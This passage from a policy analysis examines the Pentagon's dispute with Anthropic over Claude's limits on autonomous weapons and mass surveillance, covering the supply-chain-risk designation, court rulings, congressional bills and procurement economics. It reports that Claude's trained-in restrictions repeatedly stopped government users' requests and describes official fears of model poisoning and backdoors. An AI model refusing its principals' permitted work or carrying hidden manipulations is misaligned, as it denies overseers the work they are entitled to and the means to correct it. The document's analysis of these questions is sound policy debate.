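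Michael told CBS News that law and policy already barred AI from making final targeting decisions without human involvement. Yet in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI*, he asked how the military should stop a drone swarm if people react too slowly, or a Chinese hypersonic missile with 90 seconds to spare. The two statements are consistent only if the policy has exceptions. A sensible policy probably should have them, and the secretary is the obvious person to set them. But a supplier that accepts "lawful" as the limit also accepts any exceptions the secretary later adds.

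### A supplier that might refuse in a crisis

Michael says his concern about reliability began after the Maduro raid, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, quotes him asking "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight. He took the question to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how dependent they were on one provider. Michael also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to make things up or ignore instructions.

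A shutdown is the least plausible of these dangers, since Anthropic cannot reach a deployed copy of Claude. But the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). These refusals come from training, so deleting the usage policy would not prevent them.

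Any developer could in principle poison a future model, but the government's behaviour suggests that it did not much fear this from Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May government lawyers were defending the designation while other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos in April. A defender of the designation could say that finding software flaws is less dangerous than supporting combat, but the government gave the court no evidence to explain why it treated the two uses differently.

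Michael has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on Anthropic acting in bad faith. He told SecurityWeek that he spent three months giving the company scenarios. It offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and the drone swarm, but he could not predict every use of AI "for the next 20 years". In an August podcast, Michael said Anthropic's leaders responded to the missile scenario by telling him to call them, although he would have had only two minutes to shoot the missile down. He acknowledged that Anthropic denies this. On either account, the military would have needed the company's consent for any unforeseen use that fell within one of the two limits.

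The pseudonymous blogger CDR Salamander (2026) transcribed that interview in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* and added a comparison from his own service. In Kabul, he had to plan around the "national caveats" that allied governments placed on their troops. A district might have 2,500 soldiers, but only 100 who could take part in combat. Planners have to remember every such limit, often in a hurry, even when the ally keeps its word.

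The same example also supports accepting suppliers' restrictions. The coalition in Afghanistan accepted troops with caveats because the alternative was often fewer troops. Michael also complained of 25 pages of restrictions in the contracts he inherited, but Anthropic had agreed to drop most of them by the time of the ultimatum, which left the military with much less to remember.

Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told DefenseScoop that she saw no reason to be upset if Anthropic had asked how the military was using Claude. She said the technology "fails in unpredictable ways" and that she hoped the company was asking how to help the military use it safely. Officers need to be able to act without a supplier's permission, but they may also need the supplier to warn them when a model is likely to fail.

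Michael proposed to reduce dependence on any one supplier by bringing in several. "I want all of them," he said, on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". Common terms would let commanders switch models without checking a new list of restrictions. Hegseth's memorandum also called for systems built so that the military can replace one component without the main contractor's help. These measures protect the military if a supplier refuses to cooperate, goes bankrupt or gets hacked, and they do not require the government to penalise anyone.

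### Aircraft, munitions and models

In the podcast interview that CDR Salamander transcribed, Michael compared Claude to an aircraft. He said that when the military buys one from Boeing or Lockheed, the maker has no say in where it flies. The comparison works well for a model already in service. Anthropic cannot alter that copy, just as Boeing cannot recall an aircraft in flight, and the buyer decides how to use it.

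The comparison with aircraft works less well for later versions of a model. The military already depends on aircraft makers for decades of parts, repairs and software, but each new Claude model may behave in ways that neither the military nor the developer specified. A source told Axios that predicting a model's responses is harder than working out whether a metal will withstand a given heat. The military therefore needs the developer's knowledge again with each version.

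The Pentagon also has less control over AI companies than over traditional arms makers. Rostoum notes that in the past it either built critical technologies itself or tightly controlled their production. A company that builds a fighter to the Pentagon's specification, largely with public money, has few other buyers. The leading AI companies develop their models mainly for civilian customers, and Michael estimates that together they will invest a trillion dollars over the next several years. A contract worth up to $200 million gives the Pentagon little influence over companies investing that much.

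A buyer can still bargain for more control when it makes a purchase. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the dispute with Anthropic showed that the Pentagon's strategy was "conflicted".

Arms makers do state limits on their products. An aircraft's manual gives the speeds and loads beyond which the aircraft may break up, and a commander may exceed them in an emergency at his own risk. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons resembles such a limit, since he thinks present models are too unreliable for the job. On the aircraft analogy, the military should take his warning seriously and keep the right to overrule it. His objection to mass surveillance is also partly technical, because he warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its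 user intended, but it is mainly a moral condition. Arms makers can decline to make a weapon, but they do not usually sell one on condition that the buyer avoids certain lawful uses, so here the analogy favours the government.

### Rivals and other suppliers

Michael told CBS News that the military must prepare for what China is doing with AI. Rostoum points out that Chinese law requires companies to support the state's objectives, whereas American companies may refuse or set conditions. She leaves open whether this puts the United States at a disadvantage. Michael said in February that the United States was leading in AI, so the companies' freedom to refuse had not prevented it from leading in building models. He could reply that a lead matters little if the military can't use the models, but Anthropic was refusing two uses, and the Pentagon said it wanted neither.

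Other suppliers seemed willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Owen Daniels, also of CSET, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Meta, Google and xAI had been prepared to do so, which left Anthropic with limited bargaining power. OpenAI and xAI soon had agreements for classified work.

This strengthens the case for refusing Anthropic's terms but weakens the case for punishing the company. If other models can do the work, the military can buy elsewhere and Anthropic has no lasting veto. If they can't, Anthropic does have a veto, but the government would be coercing the company whose help it most needs. A defence official told Axios before the February meeting that the problem was that "they are that good" (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026).

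The government's best answer is that changing suppliers takes months and it needs protection in the meantime. That would justify requiring a supplier to continue its service during a handover, which Amodei had already offered to support, but it would not justify an exclusion with no end date.

### Refusing to buy, and going further

The modest version of the government's view is that the state may refuse to buy AI on restrictive terms. The arguments from accountability and reliability support this view well. Amodei accepted it when he wrote that choosing contractors is "the Department's prerogative". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backed Anthropic in court, also asked the judges to preserve the Pentagon's lawful powers over its supply chain.

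The strong version of this case is that the state may also punish a company for refusing to supply, or order it to do so. Luckey backed the blacklisting of Anthropic and said he would have reacted more forcefully, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). The technology analyst Ben Thompson set out one option in which the government "either destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei", in an essay discussed by Gruber (2026). Gruber read the essay as a case against rule by corporations, though he remarked that Congress was absent from the affair.

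The America First Policy Institute makes the most careful argument for going further, objecting to a supplier keeping a veto once the military depends on it. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, adds that the government may at that point treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply chain concerns. Dependence does change what a supplier owes its customer, and a company that suddenly imposed new limits during a war would be abusing its position. But Anthropic's two limits were in its terms from the start, and the Pentagon came to depend on Claude while they were in force.

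The strong version also depends on companies continuing to cooperate after the government has punished or commanded one of them. Some officials expected pressure to help, and one acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies. Michael took encouragement from Google, which returned to military work after leaving Project Maven. But Google returned without having been designated a supply chain risk, so its return is evidence that a reluctant company can change its mind, but little evidence about the effect of force. Companies could also all sign and then cooperate less, by sending the military weaker models, fewer engineers or less candid warnings.

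## The case against compulsion

Most critics of the government's conduct do not think Anthropic should decide how the armed forces fight. Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before leaving government, said he shared the Pentagon's concern about private control over the military's use of technology. In a primer reprinted in *Anthropic and the Department of War* (thezvi, 2026), Ball wrote that cancelling Anthropic's contract was "obviously the best" option compared with the two measures that Hegseth had threatened.

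These critics oppose compulsion, arguing that a supplier knows where its model is unreliable and that sellers often attach conditions to what they sell. They also expect companies that saw Anthropic punished to avoid defence work, or to take it without voicing their doubts.

### What the supplier knows

Anthropic's usage policy excludes "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court accepted that language models can behave in ways their trainers did not intend or repeat mistaken judgements from their training data, and that this is more dangerous when a model acts with little supervision. Amodei applied this to autonomous weapons, saying that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk.

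In early 2026, The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential to national security* found that Claude was among the worst of the leading models at visual and spatial tasks, and concluded that a weapon run by Claude would endanger American troops. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told the magazine that the other companies knew their models were unreliable too, but that they could easily agree to "all lawful uses" while they worked only on unclassified networks.

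The military has its own knowledge, however, and its tests of each new version may find failures that the company would miss. At the May hearing, Judges Katsas and Rao also turned the argument about unreliability against Anthropic, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported. But that reasoning would exclude every frontier model, since the government admits that the others are no more transparent.

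The supplier's knowledge of its model is a good reason for the military to listen to the supplier, and for the supplier to refuse to vouch for some uses. But it doesn't settle who should decide when a model is reliable enough. Amodei's offer of joint research implies that Anthropic might one day lift its limit on autonomous weapons, but he didn't say what test a model would have to pass first. Concerns about reliability also give little support to the limit on surveillance, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance easier.

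### Conditions of sale

In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations defended Anthropic's right to set terms. They pointed out that Congress has for over thirty years told agencies to buy products already on the commercial market wherever practicable, which saves the cost of research and long specifications. Agencies traditionally accept the seller's usual terms and add only the clauses that the law requires or that fit normal commercial practice. On this view, Anthropic behaved like any other software company, and the Pentagon should not have treated a disagreement over terms as a security threat.

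Sellers also restrict products that have both civilian and military uses. Sun Microsystems long warned in its Java licence that it had not designed the software for use in nuclear facilities. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a restriction that suited American policy.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security) that the Pentagon "is not a normal customer". It buys tanks, artillery and hand grenades without "ethical guard rails". Most commercial terms protect the seller against lawsuits or copying, and few limit the lawful missions an army can use a product for. So commercial practice shows that a supplier can ask for limits without being hostile, but the Pentagon is free to refuse them.

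The case against compulsion is stronger once the Pentagon has accepted a contractual limit. thezvi distinguished between declining to put a restriction into a new contract and demanding, under threat, that a supplier remove one from a signed contract. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Duffy extended the concern to OpenAI. OpenAI said its own agreement with the Pentagon contained red lines, but it can enforce them only by ending the contract if the government breaks them. Anthropic had also assumed it could walk away. Duffy argued that if the government punishes suppliers for leaving, a limit in a military contract holds only as far as the government is willing to respect it.

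Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* argues that "lawful purposes" is a poor substitute for such limits, because what is lawful can depend on classified interpretations and executive discretion. A company also cannot check compliance inside classified systems. That was equally true of Anthropic's two limits, but they gave Anthropic clearer grounds for complaint if a breach came to light.

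### Why other companies might stay away

TechNet and the other associations predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. Anthropic's figures show why they might. If a penalty like the one it faced cost $2 billion, a company that saw a one-in-ten chance of a similar dispute would gain nothing on average by bidding for a $200 million agreement, even if the whole amount were profit.

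The designation also burdened companies that had no part in the dispute. Contractors use Claude to write code for their own products, and often cannot tell afterwards which parts it wrote. Some of the associations' members would need at least six months to replace Claude, yet the Pentagon wanted them to begin complying within days or weeks. Duffy added that the government had designated no Chinese AI company, so American AI had become riskier for defence contractors relative to Chinese models that anyone can download.

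The Argument predicted that Anthropic's rivals would conclude they should never have anything to do with the military. Anthropic had exposed itself to the government's threats by doing the work needed to put its model on classified networks, while companies without that infrastructure had a convenient excuse for staying out.

But a company can greatly reduce its risk by accepting an any-lawful-use clause, as xAI reportedly did for classified work in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum. The penalty therefore mainly deters companies that want to set limits, which may be what officials intended. It harms defence only if those companies offer something the others lack, such as a better model or more careful testing. Accepting the clause doesn't make a company entirely safe either, since government lawyers later said they would have feared hidden changes to Claude under any contract terms.

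The trade associations also have an interest in predicting that companies will leave, and they named no member that had done so.

### Doubts that suppliers keep to themselves

Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's question about a military operation among the reasons for designating the company. The record does not show whether the executive who asked was worried about Claude's ability to do the job or about the legality or morality of the use. In a later court declaration, Michael also cited a leaked message to Anthropic staff in which Amodei criticised the Pentagon and OpenAI. Amodei apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). A cautious lawyer at another AI company would notice that the government used both a question to a contractor and an internal message as evidence against a supplier.

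If an engineer at that company suspected that a new model was misreading a certain kind of radar image, telling the military could save lives, but it could also create a record of the supplier questioning an operation. The engineer might still send the warning, but later and in vaguer words, after lawyers had edited it. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. The Argument predicted that AI companies would become "much more inclined to work in secrecy".

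The government could answer that it penalised Anthropic for refusing a contract term, as the D.C. Circuit found, and that it does not object to technical warnings. Suppliers already had a reason to hide faults, because admitting one can lose them a sale. They also have reason to disclose faults, because a company that concealed one would be in far worse trouble if the model failed in combat. Punishment gives suppliers another reason to stay silent, but nobody knows how much difference it makes, because unsent warnings leave no record.

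If the best AI companies keep competing for defence contracts, the argument that compulsion deters them fails. The argument about candour could still hold, because a company can sign a contract and deliver its model but say less about the model's faults. The other two arguments do not depend on how companies react. Anthropic's signing a contract does not change whether Claude can safely run a weapon, and if it is unjust to punish a company for an ordinary condition of sale, it is still unjust when the company gives in.

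### Both a danger and a necessity

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national security. The trade associations saw a similar contradiction when the Pentagon later called the risk "urgent" but ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the service for six months.

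The government can reasonably reply that a supplier can be dangerous because it is necessary. Before 2022, several European countries depended on Russian gas and so had to fear that Russia would cut it off. The D.C. Circuit described a similar danger from Anthropic, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). If the danger is refusal, the government can either order the company to supply its model or find a replacement, and it may need to keep the old model running while it looks for one.

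This reply does not work if the danger is sabotage. A government that believed a company might poison its models would not order it to supply more of them. Yet Michael warned of hidden biases and backdoors in his memorandum, and told the appeals court that the Pentagon was still assessing with counterintelligence officials whether Claude might contain technical exploits. The reply also leaves the claim of urgency unexplained. FASCSA normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond before an exclusion. If the Pentagon could safely use Claude for another six months, it could probably have waited 30 days for Anthropic's response.

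### Posture, substitutes and the veto

Schneier and Sanders admired Amodei's stance but called it "primarily posturing". They wrote that Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it partnered with Palantir in 2024 and with the Pentagon a year later. It sells itself as the moral and trustworthy AI company, and a public fight with Hegseth may have been worth more to it than the contracts it lost. The government later cited reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown during the spring, but the California court gave them little weight because it had already blocked the sanctions.

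Anthropic may well have gained from the publicity, but it had kept to both limits since long before it began. A company can profit from a position it sincerely holds. Anthropic's motives also do not affect whether Claude is fit to control a weapon.

Schneier and Sanders, writing in Schneier on Security, also doubted that the Pentagon needed Anthropic. The leading models perform about equally well, and users prefer the best one to the second or even the tenth only about six times in ten. The Pentagon had also deployed dozens of open-weight models, which it can run without the developer's continuing consent. But general users' preferences are weak evidence of how well a model does intelligence work. thezvi wrote that Palantir's Maven Smart System, then in use in major operations, could not do its job without Claude. Schneier and Sanders did not think that having substitutes justified force,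 and they called the Pentagon's "vindictive threats" the only abnormal part of the negotiation.

The objection that an unelected company should not have a veto over military uses of AI is harder to answer. One policy expert told The Argument that the Pentagon would have reacted the same way if Anthropic had forbidden it to "nuke the moon", because the Pentagon objected to a company setting any terms at all. After the August ruling, AFPI agreed with Judge Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But it thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Duffy condemned the punishment but also wrote that Congress, not a company's terms of service, should set the legal boundaries for AI in war.

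Amodei replied on 5 March that Anthropic's exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and gave the company no part in operational decisions. A limit fixed in advance is less intrusive than a right to approve missions, though it still rules out some lawful missions. The government can use other companies for the excluded work as long as they are willing to do it.

The critics' best argument against compulsion is that the government can buy elsewhere, but a joint refusal by the companies would undermine it. An article in Just Security urged OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to reject the Pentagon's demand together, arguing that the scarcity of frontier models gives their makers leverage only if they act collectively. A joint refusal would protect each company from losing business to the others. It would also leave the military with open-weight models or a much stronger motive to use the Defense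 Production Act.

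## The case for rules made by legislatures and shared bodies

If AI companies jointly refused the Pentagon's terms, bargaining power would decide the limits on military AI, as it does when the Pentagon insists on an any-lawful-use clause. Supporters of a third view think these limits are too important to settle that way. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, published the day before Hegseth's deadline, Castro (2026), of the technology think tank ITIF, argued that the limits belong "in statute and doctrine". He thought that the Pentagon should keep the final say over lawful uses and that Anthropic was free to decline a sale. But he objected that if contract pressure can remove a guardrail, everyone will treat guardrails as negotiable.

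Many people on both sides of the dispute, including Michael and Duffy, would accept this, but they disagree about what should apply in the meantime.

### Limits set by contract

The most detailed criticism of private terms is *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), written by a specialist in government procurement law. It calls the American approach "regulation by contract" because agreements with individual vendors now set many of the rules that statutes and regulations would otherwise set.

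Outsiders can rarely read these agreements in full or tell what kind of contract they are. Many are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form the Pentagon uses to buy prototypes quickly. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was one. Such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses for ordinary federal contracts, and outside the statute on contract disputes. The company has only the protections it negotiated, so nobody can judge whether a published red line is enforceable without the full text.

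A contract also binds only those who sign it, so an office could try another supplier for a use that Claude's terms prohibit. The terms for a single model may also depend on how it reaches the user. An integrator such as Palantir has its own agreement with the developer, and Tillipman points out that this agreement may govern how the military uses the model in the field.

The parties to a contract can change it as soon as they agree to. OpenAI amended its surveillance terms within days of signing, after a public backlash, and a future chief executive could agree to drop the new wording just as quickly.

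Contract enforcement usually comes too late to prevent a breach. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that believes the government has broken the terms must normally keep working and claim money afterwards. It may be able to end the contract, but that does not undo a use that has already happened. An American whose records the military analysed in breach of Anthropic's terms would have even less recourse, because they would have no contract to sue on and would probably never find out.

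Procurement can also spread a policy across the government without a vote in Congress. Tillipman notes that the General Services Administration's draft clause for civilian agencies would bar AI systems from refusing requests based on the supplier's discretionary policies.

These are good reasons to move the limits into law, but they give a company little reason to drop its own limits before that happens. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a contract contains, but a company's limits can still cover gaps in those laws.

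### Companies that bargain alone

The government acted against Anthropic again in June 2026, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He cited national security, and the two sides disagreed about a flaw that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid breaching the order.

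*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, used this episode to argue for shared standards on who may have access to frontier models. Without them, each developer risks "negotiating its terms bilaterally and in isolation", and the government can press one company at a time. A company that refuses stands out, and its rivals can gain by accepting. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under a common standard, a company that refused could point to a rule that its competitors also followed. RUSI did not expect this to remove the pressure, but thought it would give companies more political weight to resist.

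The argument is stronger for testers' access than for limits on use. Developers have similar reasons to want an agreed way of letting testers in, but they disagree and compete over military uses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want", according to Tillipman. A voluntary standard on uses would lose much of its force as soon as one leading company ignored it.

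A standard that every company followed would create a different problem, because sellers who agree on what they will not supply are acting much like a cartel. In 1983, for example, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C. stopped taking new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean a better defence for poor people, but in 1990 the US Supreme Court held that they had broken antitrust law.

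Safety is not necessarily a defence either. In 1978 the Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept the dangers of competition as a reason to suppress it. AI companies that jointly refused to supply autonomous weapons could argue that they were not trying to raise prices. But they would still be competitors denying a lawful buyer a choice, and would run a serious risk of losing in court.

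A common standard could let companies collude against a legitimate buyer if it covers which tasks they will refuse, because they would then be making the military's decision for it. If the standard covers only how to test a model for a task and report its failures, the military can still buy what it likes and will know more about what it is buying.

Working through a standards body reduces the danger but does not remove it. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel conduit (the piping that protects electrical wires) had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product.

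Companies have two safer ways to act together. Antitrust law lets them lobby Congress jointly. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. In both cases a public authority has to approve the result. A statute would also bind the armed forces when they run an open-weight model, which no agreement among the leading developers could do.

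### What Congress has done

Congress makes much of its defence policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, which *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes in detail. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the models it uses, and section 1513 requires security rules for AI contractors. Under section 1061, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its review of an autonomous weapon.

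The same act bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, much as the 2019 act effectively banned the government from using Huawei and ZTE. Congress made those exclusions in public legislation, but Anthropic learned the grounds for its exclusion only afterwards.

Most of the 2026 provisions require the Pentagon to write rules but let it decide their content. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its fiscal year 2027 draft, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's AI sections largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. They also include much of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The Republican majority accepted this language into the committee's base text.

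The Coons-Reed draft (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) would require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons and military AI, including a means to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets, and report failures and near misses to a central repository. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work under realistic conditions against an adversary that adapts. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets.

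The draft would also ban using such technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This appears to cover Amodei's example of purchased records. But the Arms Control Association found the draft less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills, and the ban's reach would depend largely on how the government interpreted words such as "profile".

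The House took a different approach in an early print from its Armed Services Committee, which included section 1512, on deploying AI models rapidly, and section 1513, on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The draft would give the Pentagon a year to revise that policy and require it to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

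#### Reporting on models already in use

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill on the companies that supply frontier AI. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that it would apply to contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. The secretary of defense would have 180 days to issue regulations on what these contractors must report, and would also produce voluntary guidance for them.

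Companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that someone would need to copy the model. They would also have to report when a model had evaded its safeguards or taken unrequested autonomous actions. They would certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour once they found it to be material.

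This would help suppliers raise doubts that they now keep to themselves. An engineer who warned the Pentagon about a model's behaviour would be obeying the law, so the warning would be harder to treat as a sign of hostility. The protection is incomplete, because the reports would go to the same department that held it against Anthropic when the company asked about a military operation. Another limit is that the duties Vincent lists fall on the companies, so a developer would have to explain how its model behaves without learning any more about how the military uses it.

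#### The defence bill in December

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the fiscal year 2027 act on 8 December. Negotiators worked from the Senate committee's draft and the version the House passed on 22 July. The House print, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still had a blank bill number, so it was a negotiated proposal and not yet law.

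Several sections of that text bear on AI and testing:

| Section | Subject |
|---|---|
| 212 | The deputy directors of operational testing, and access to the test office's annual reports |
| 217 | A test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs |
| 218 | An alternative testing pathway for certain acquisition programmes |
| 226 | Autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels |
| 234 | A pilot programme on automated data security tools for AI systems |

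These sections concern testing, autonomy and security, but do not settle the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The June draft is also an unreliable guide to the final act, because negotiators often remove provisions late. Zengerle (2026), in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*, reported one such removal on 9 December. A year earlier, Congress dropped a proposal to override state AI laws shortly before passing that year's act.

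Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that lawmakers were proposing frameworks for assessing supply-chain risk and bans on certain sources. But the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the June draft listed no change to FASCSA among the cyber and AI provisions. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, noted that the "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Congress could write that expectation into FASCSA by replacing "any person" with "an adversary", the older law's wording, or by requiring evidence of deception. Without such a change or a successful rehearing, the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" will stand.

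### Slow laws and secret uses

Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, but the Senate could not begin debating its defence bill in July because a procedural vote on the 14th fell short of the 60 votes needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records the vote as 50 to 46 in favour.

Passing a law does not guarantee that the AI systems the military uses will be assessed. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish the assessment framework that the 2026 act requires, and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their public release, so the military will probably have replaced many of today's models before those assessments are due. The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this may exclude some of the most powerful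 systems, if few people have access to them.

Speed can still be a poor reason to leave the rules to the executive. On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons, and a successor could change it again just as fast. Basumallik and colleagues suggest Congress could write detailed limits that expire after one or two years, which would force it to revisit them. It could also write lasting testing and reporting duties into statute and leave technical standards to bodies that can revise them more often.

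Secrecy is the harder problem because statutes, like contracts, need someone to enforce them, and people who suspect secret surveillance have trouble challenging it in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Congressional committees can see classified material, but they depend heavily on what the Pentagon tells them.

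The Senate draft would give those committees more to inspect by requiring the military to record how it selected targets and when systems failed. Someone would have to examine those records, but the Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the operational test office by two-thirds, while the draft would give it more work. Even so, Congress can demand documents, summon officials and withhold money, none of which a supplier can do when it suspects that the military has broken its terms.

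### Whose terms would become law

A statute may adopt one side's position. The Senate draft's position on weapons is close to the Pentagon's. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's directive. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service has explained that the directive does not require manual control, and that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Basumallik and colleagues, who cite Sayler's reading, add that the draft leaves unclear whether the Pentagon could still waive its review for urgent military need.

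The Senate draft adds requirements for supervision and a means of stopping the weapon. But a weapon that chose and attacked its own targets could probably meet these requirements if a commander had set the conditions and could intervene. Anthropic wanted to rule out at least some weapons of this kind until models became more reliable. On surveillance, the draft is closer to Anthropic's position, because it would prohibit uses that the Pentagon had been willing to leave to existing law.

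Other proposals would give the public more than either side had asked for. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, published in his office's *HALO Act Text* (2026), covers systems that only recommend targets as well as those that attack them. The secretary would have 90 days after the bill became law to make rules for a clear chain of command over each system. These rules would build on the argument that officials answer for the use of force by making it easier to identify the official responsible. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also called for robust limits in the 2027 act.

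Rules for suppliers could be equally specific. In *A policy gap is threatening the Pentagon's AI innovation pipeline*, Plummer, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed requiring AI companies to meet basic safety standards and document their models' intended uses before the military deploys them. If Claude's intended uses had been documented this way, Anthropic and the Pentagon could have argued about autonomous weapons before the military came to depend on the model.

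Even if Congress adopted the Pentagon's terms, they would be in a public law that applied to every supplier and that voters could hold their representatives accountable for. But a law on how the military may use AI would not by itself stop the secretary from designating a company that refused to support some of the uses that remained lawful. Congress would have to limit that penalty separately.

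## Do companies cooperate less after being forced?

Whether Congress should limit the penalty depends partly on how other companies react to it. If they avoid defence work or put less into it, the military loses some of their help each time it punishes a supplier. If they sign anyway, Hegseth's threats got him his terms with little harm to the military. Economics gives some reason to expect companies to pull back, but most of what they have done in public since February looks more like signing anyway.

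### The hold-up problem

A firm that lays a railway line to a single mine can't move the track if the mine's owner later refuses to pay the agreed rate. It has already spent the money, so it will accept almost any rate that covers the cost of running the trains. Economists call this hold-up. A firm that expects it may build a cheaper line or none at all, which leaves the mine's owner worse off too.

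Preparing an AI model for a classified network is a similar investment. Suppose a developer expects a classified product to bring in v, must spend c to build it, and sees a chance p that the government will later change the terms and impose a penalty L on it for refusing them. The developer gains on average only if v − pL is greater than c. Take v = $200 million, c = $120 million and L = $500 million. These figures are invented, although the first matches the ceiling on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. The developer would make $80 million without the penalty, so it should build only if p is below 80/500, or 16%. If L were $2 billion, the limit would fall to 4%.

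Once the developer has spent its $120 million, the government can demand more. If the government could only cancel the contract, the developer would accept new terms costing it up to $200 million, because it would lose that much by refusing. If refusing also brought a guaranteed $500 million penalty, it would accept terms costing it up to $700 million.

The argument so far applies to a developer that intends to insist on limits. A developer that will sign whatever the government offers faces a much smaller risk of a penalty, but may upset its staff and customers. Suppose upsetting them costs it $30 million. If p is 20%, a developer that insists on limits loses $20 million on average, one that signs without limits makes $50 million, and one that stays out makes nothing. A penalty can therefore increase the number of companies that sign on the government's terms, so a long list of signatures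 does not refute the hold-up argument. The damage should appear as lower spending on things that are useful only to the government, such as custom models or engineers with security clearances.

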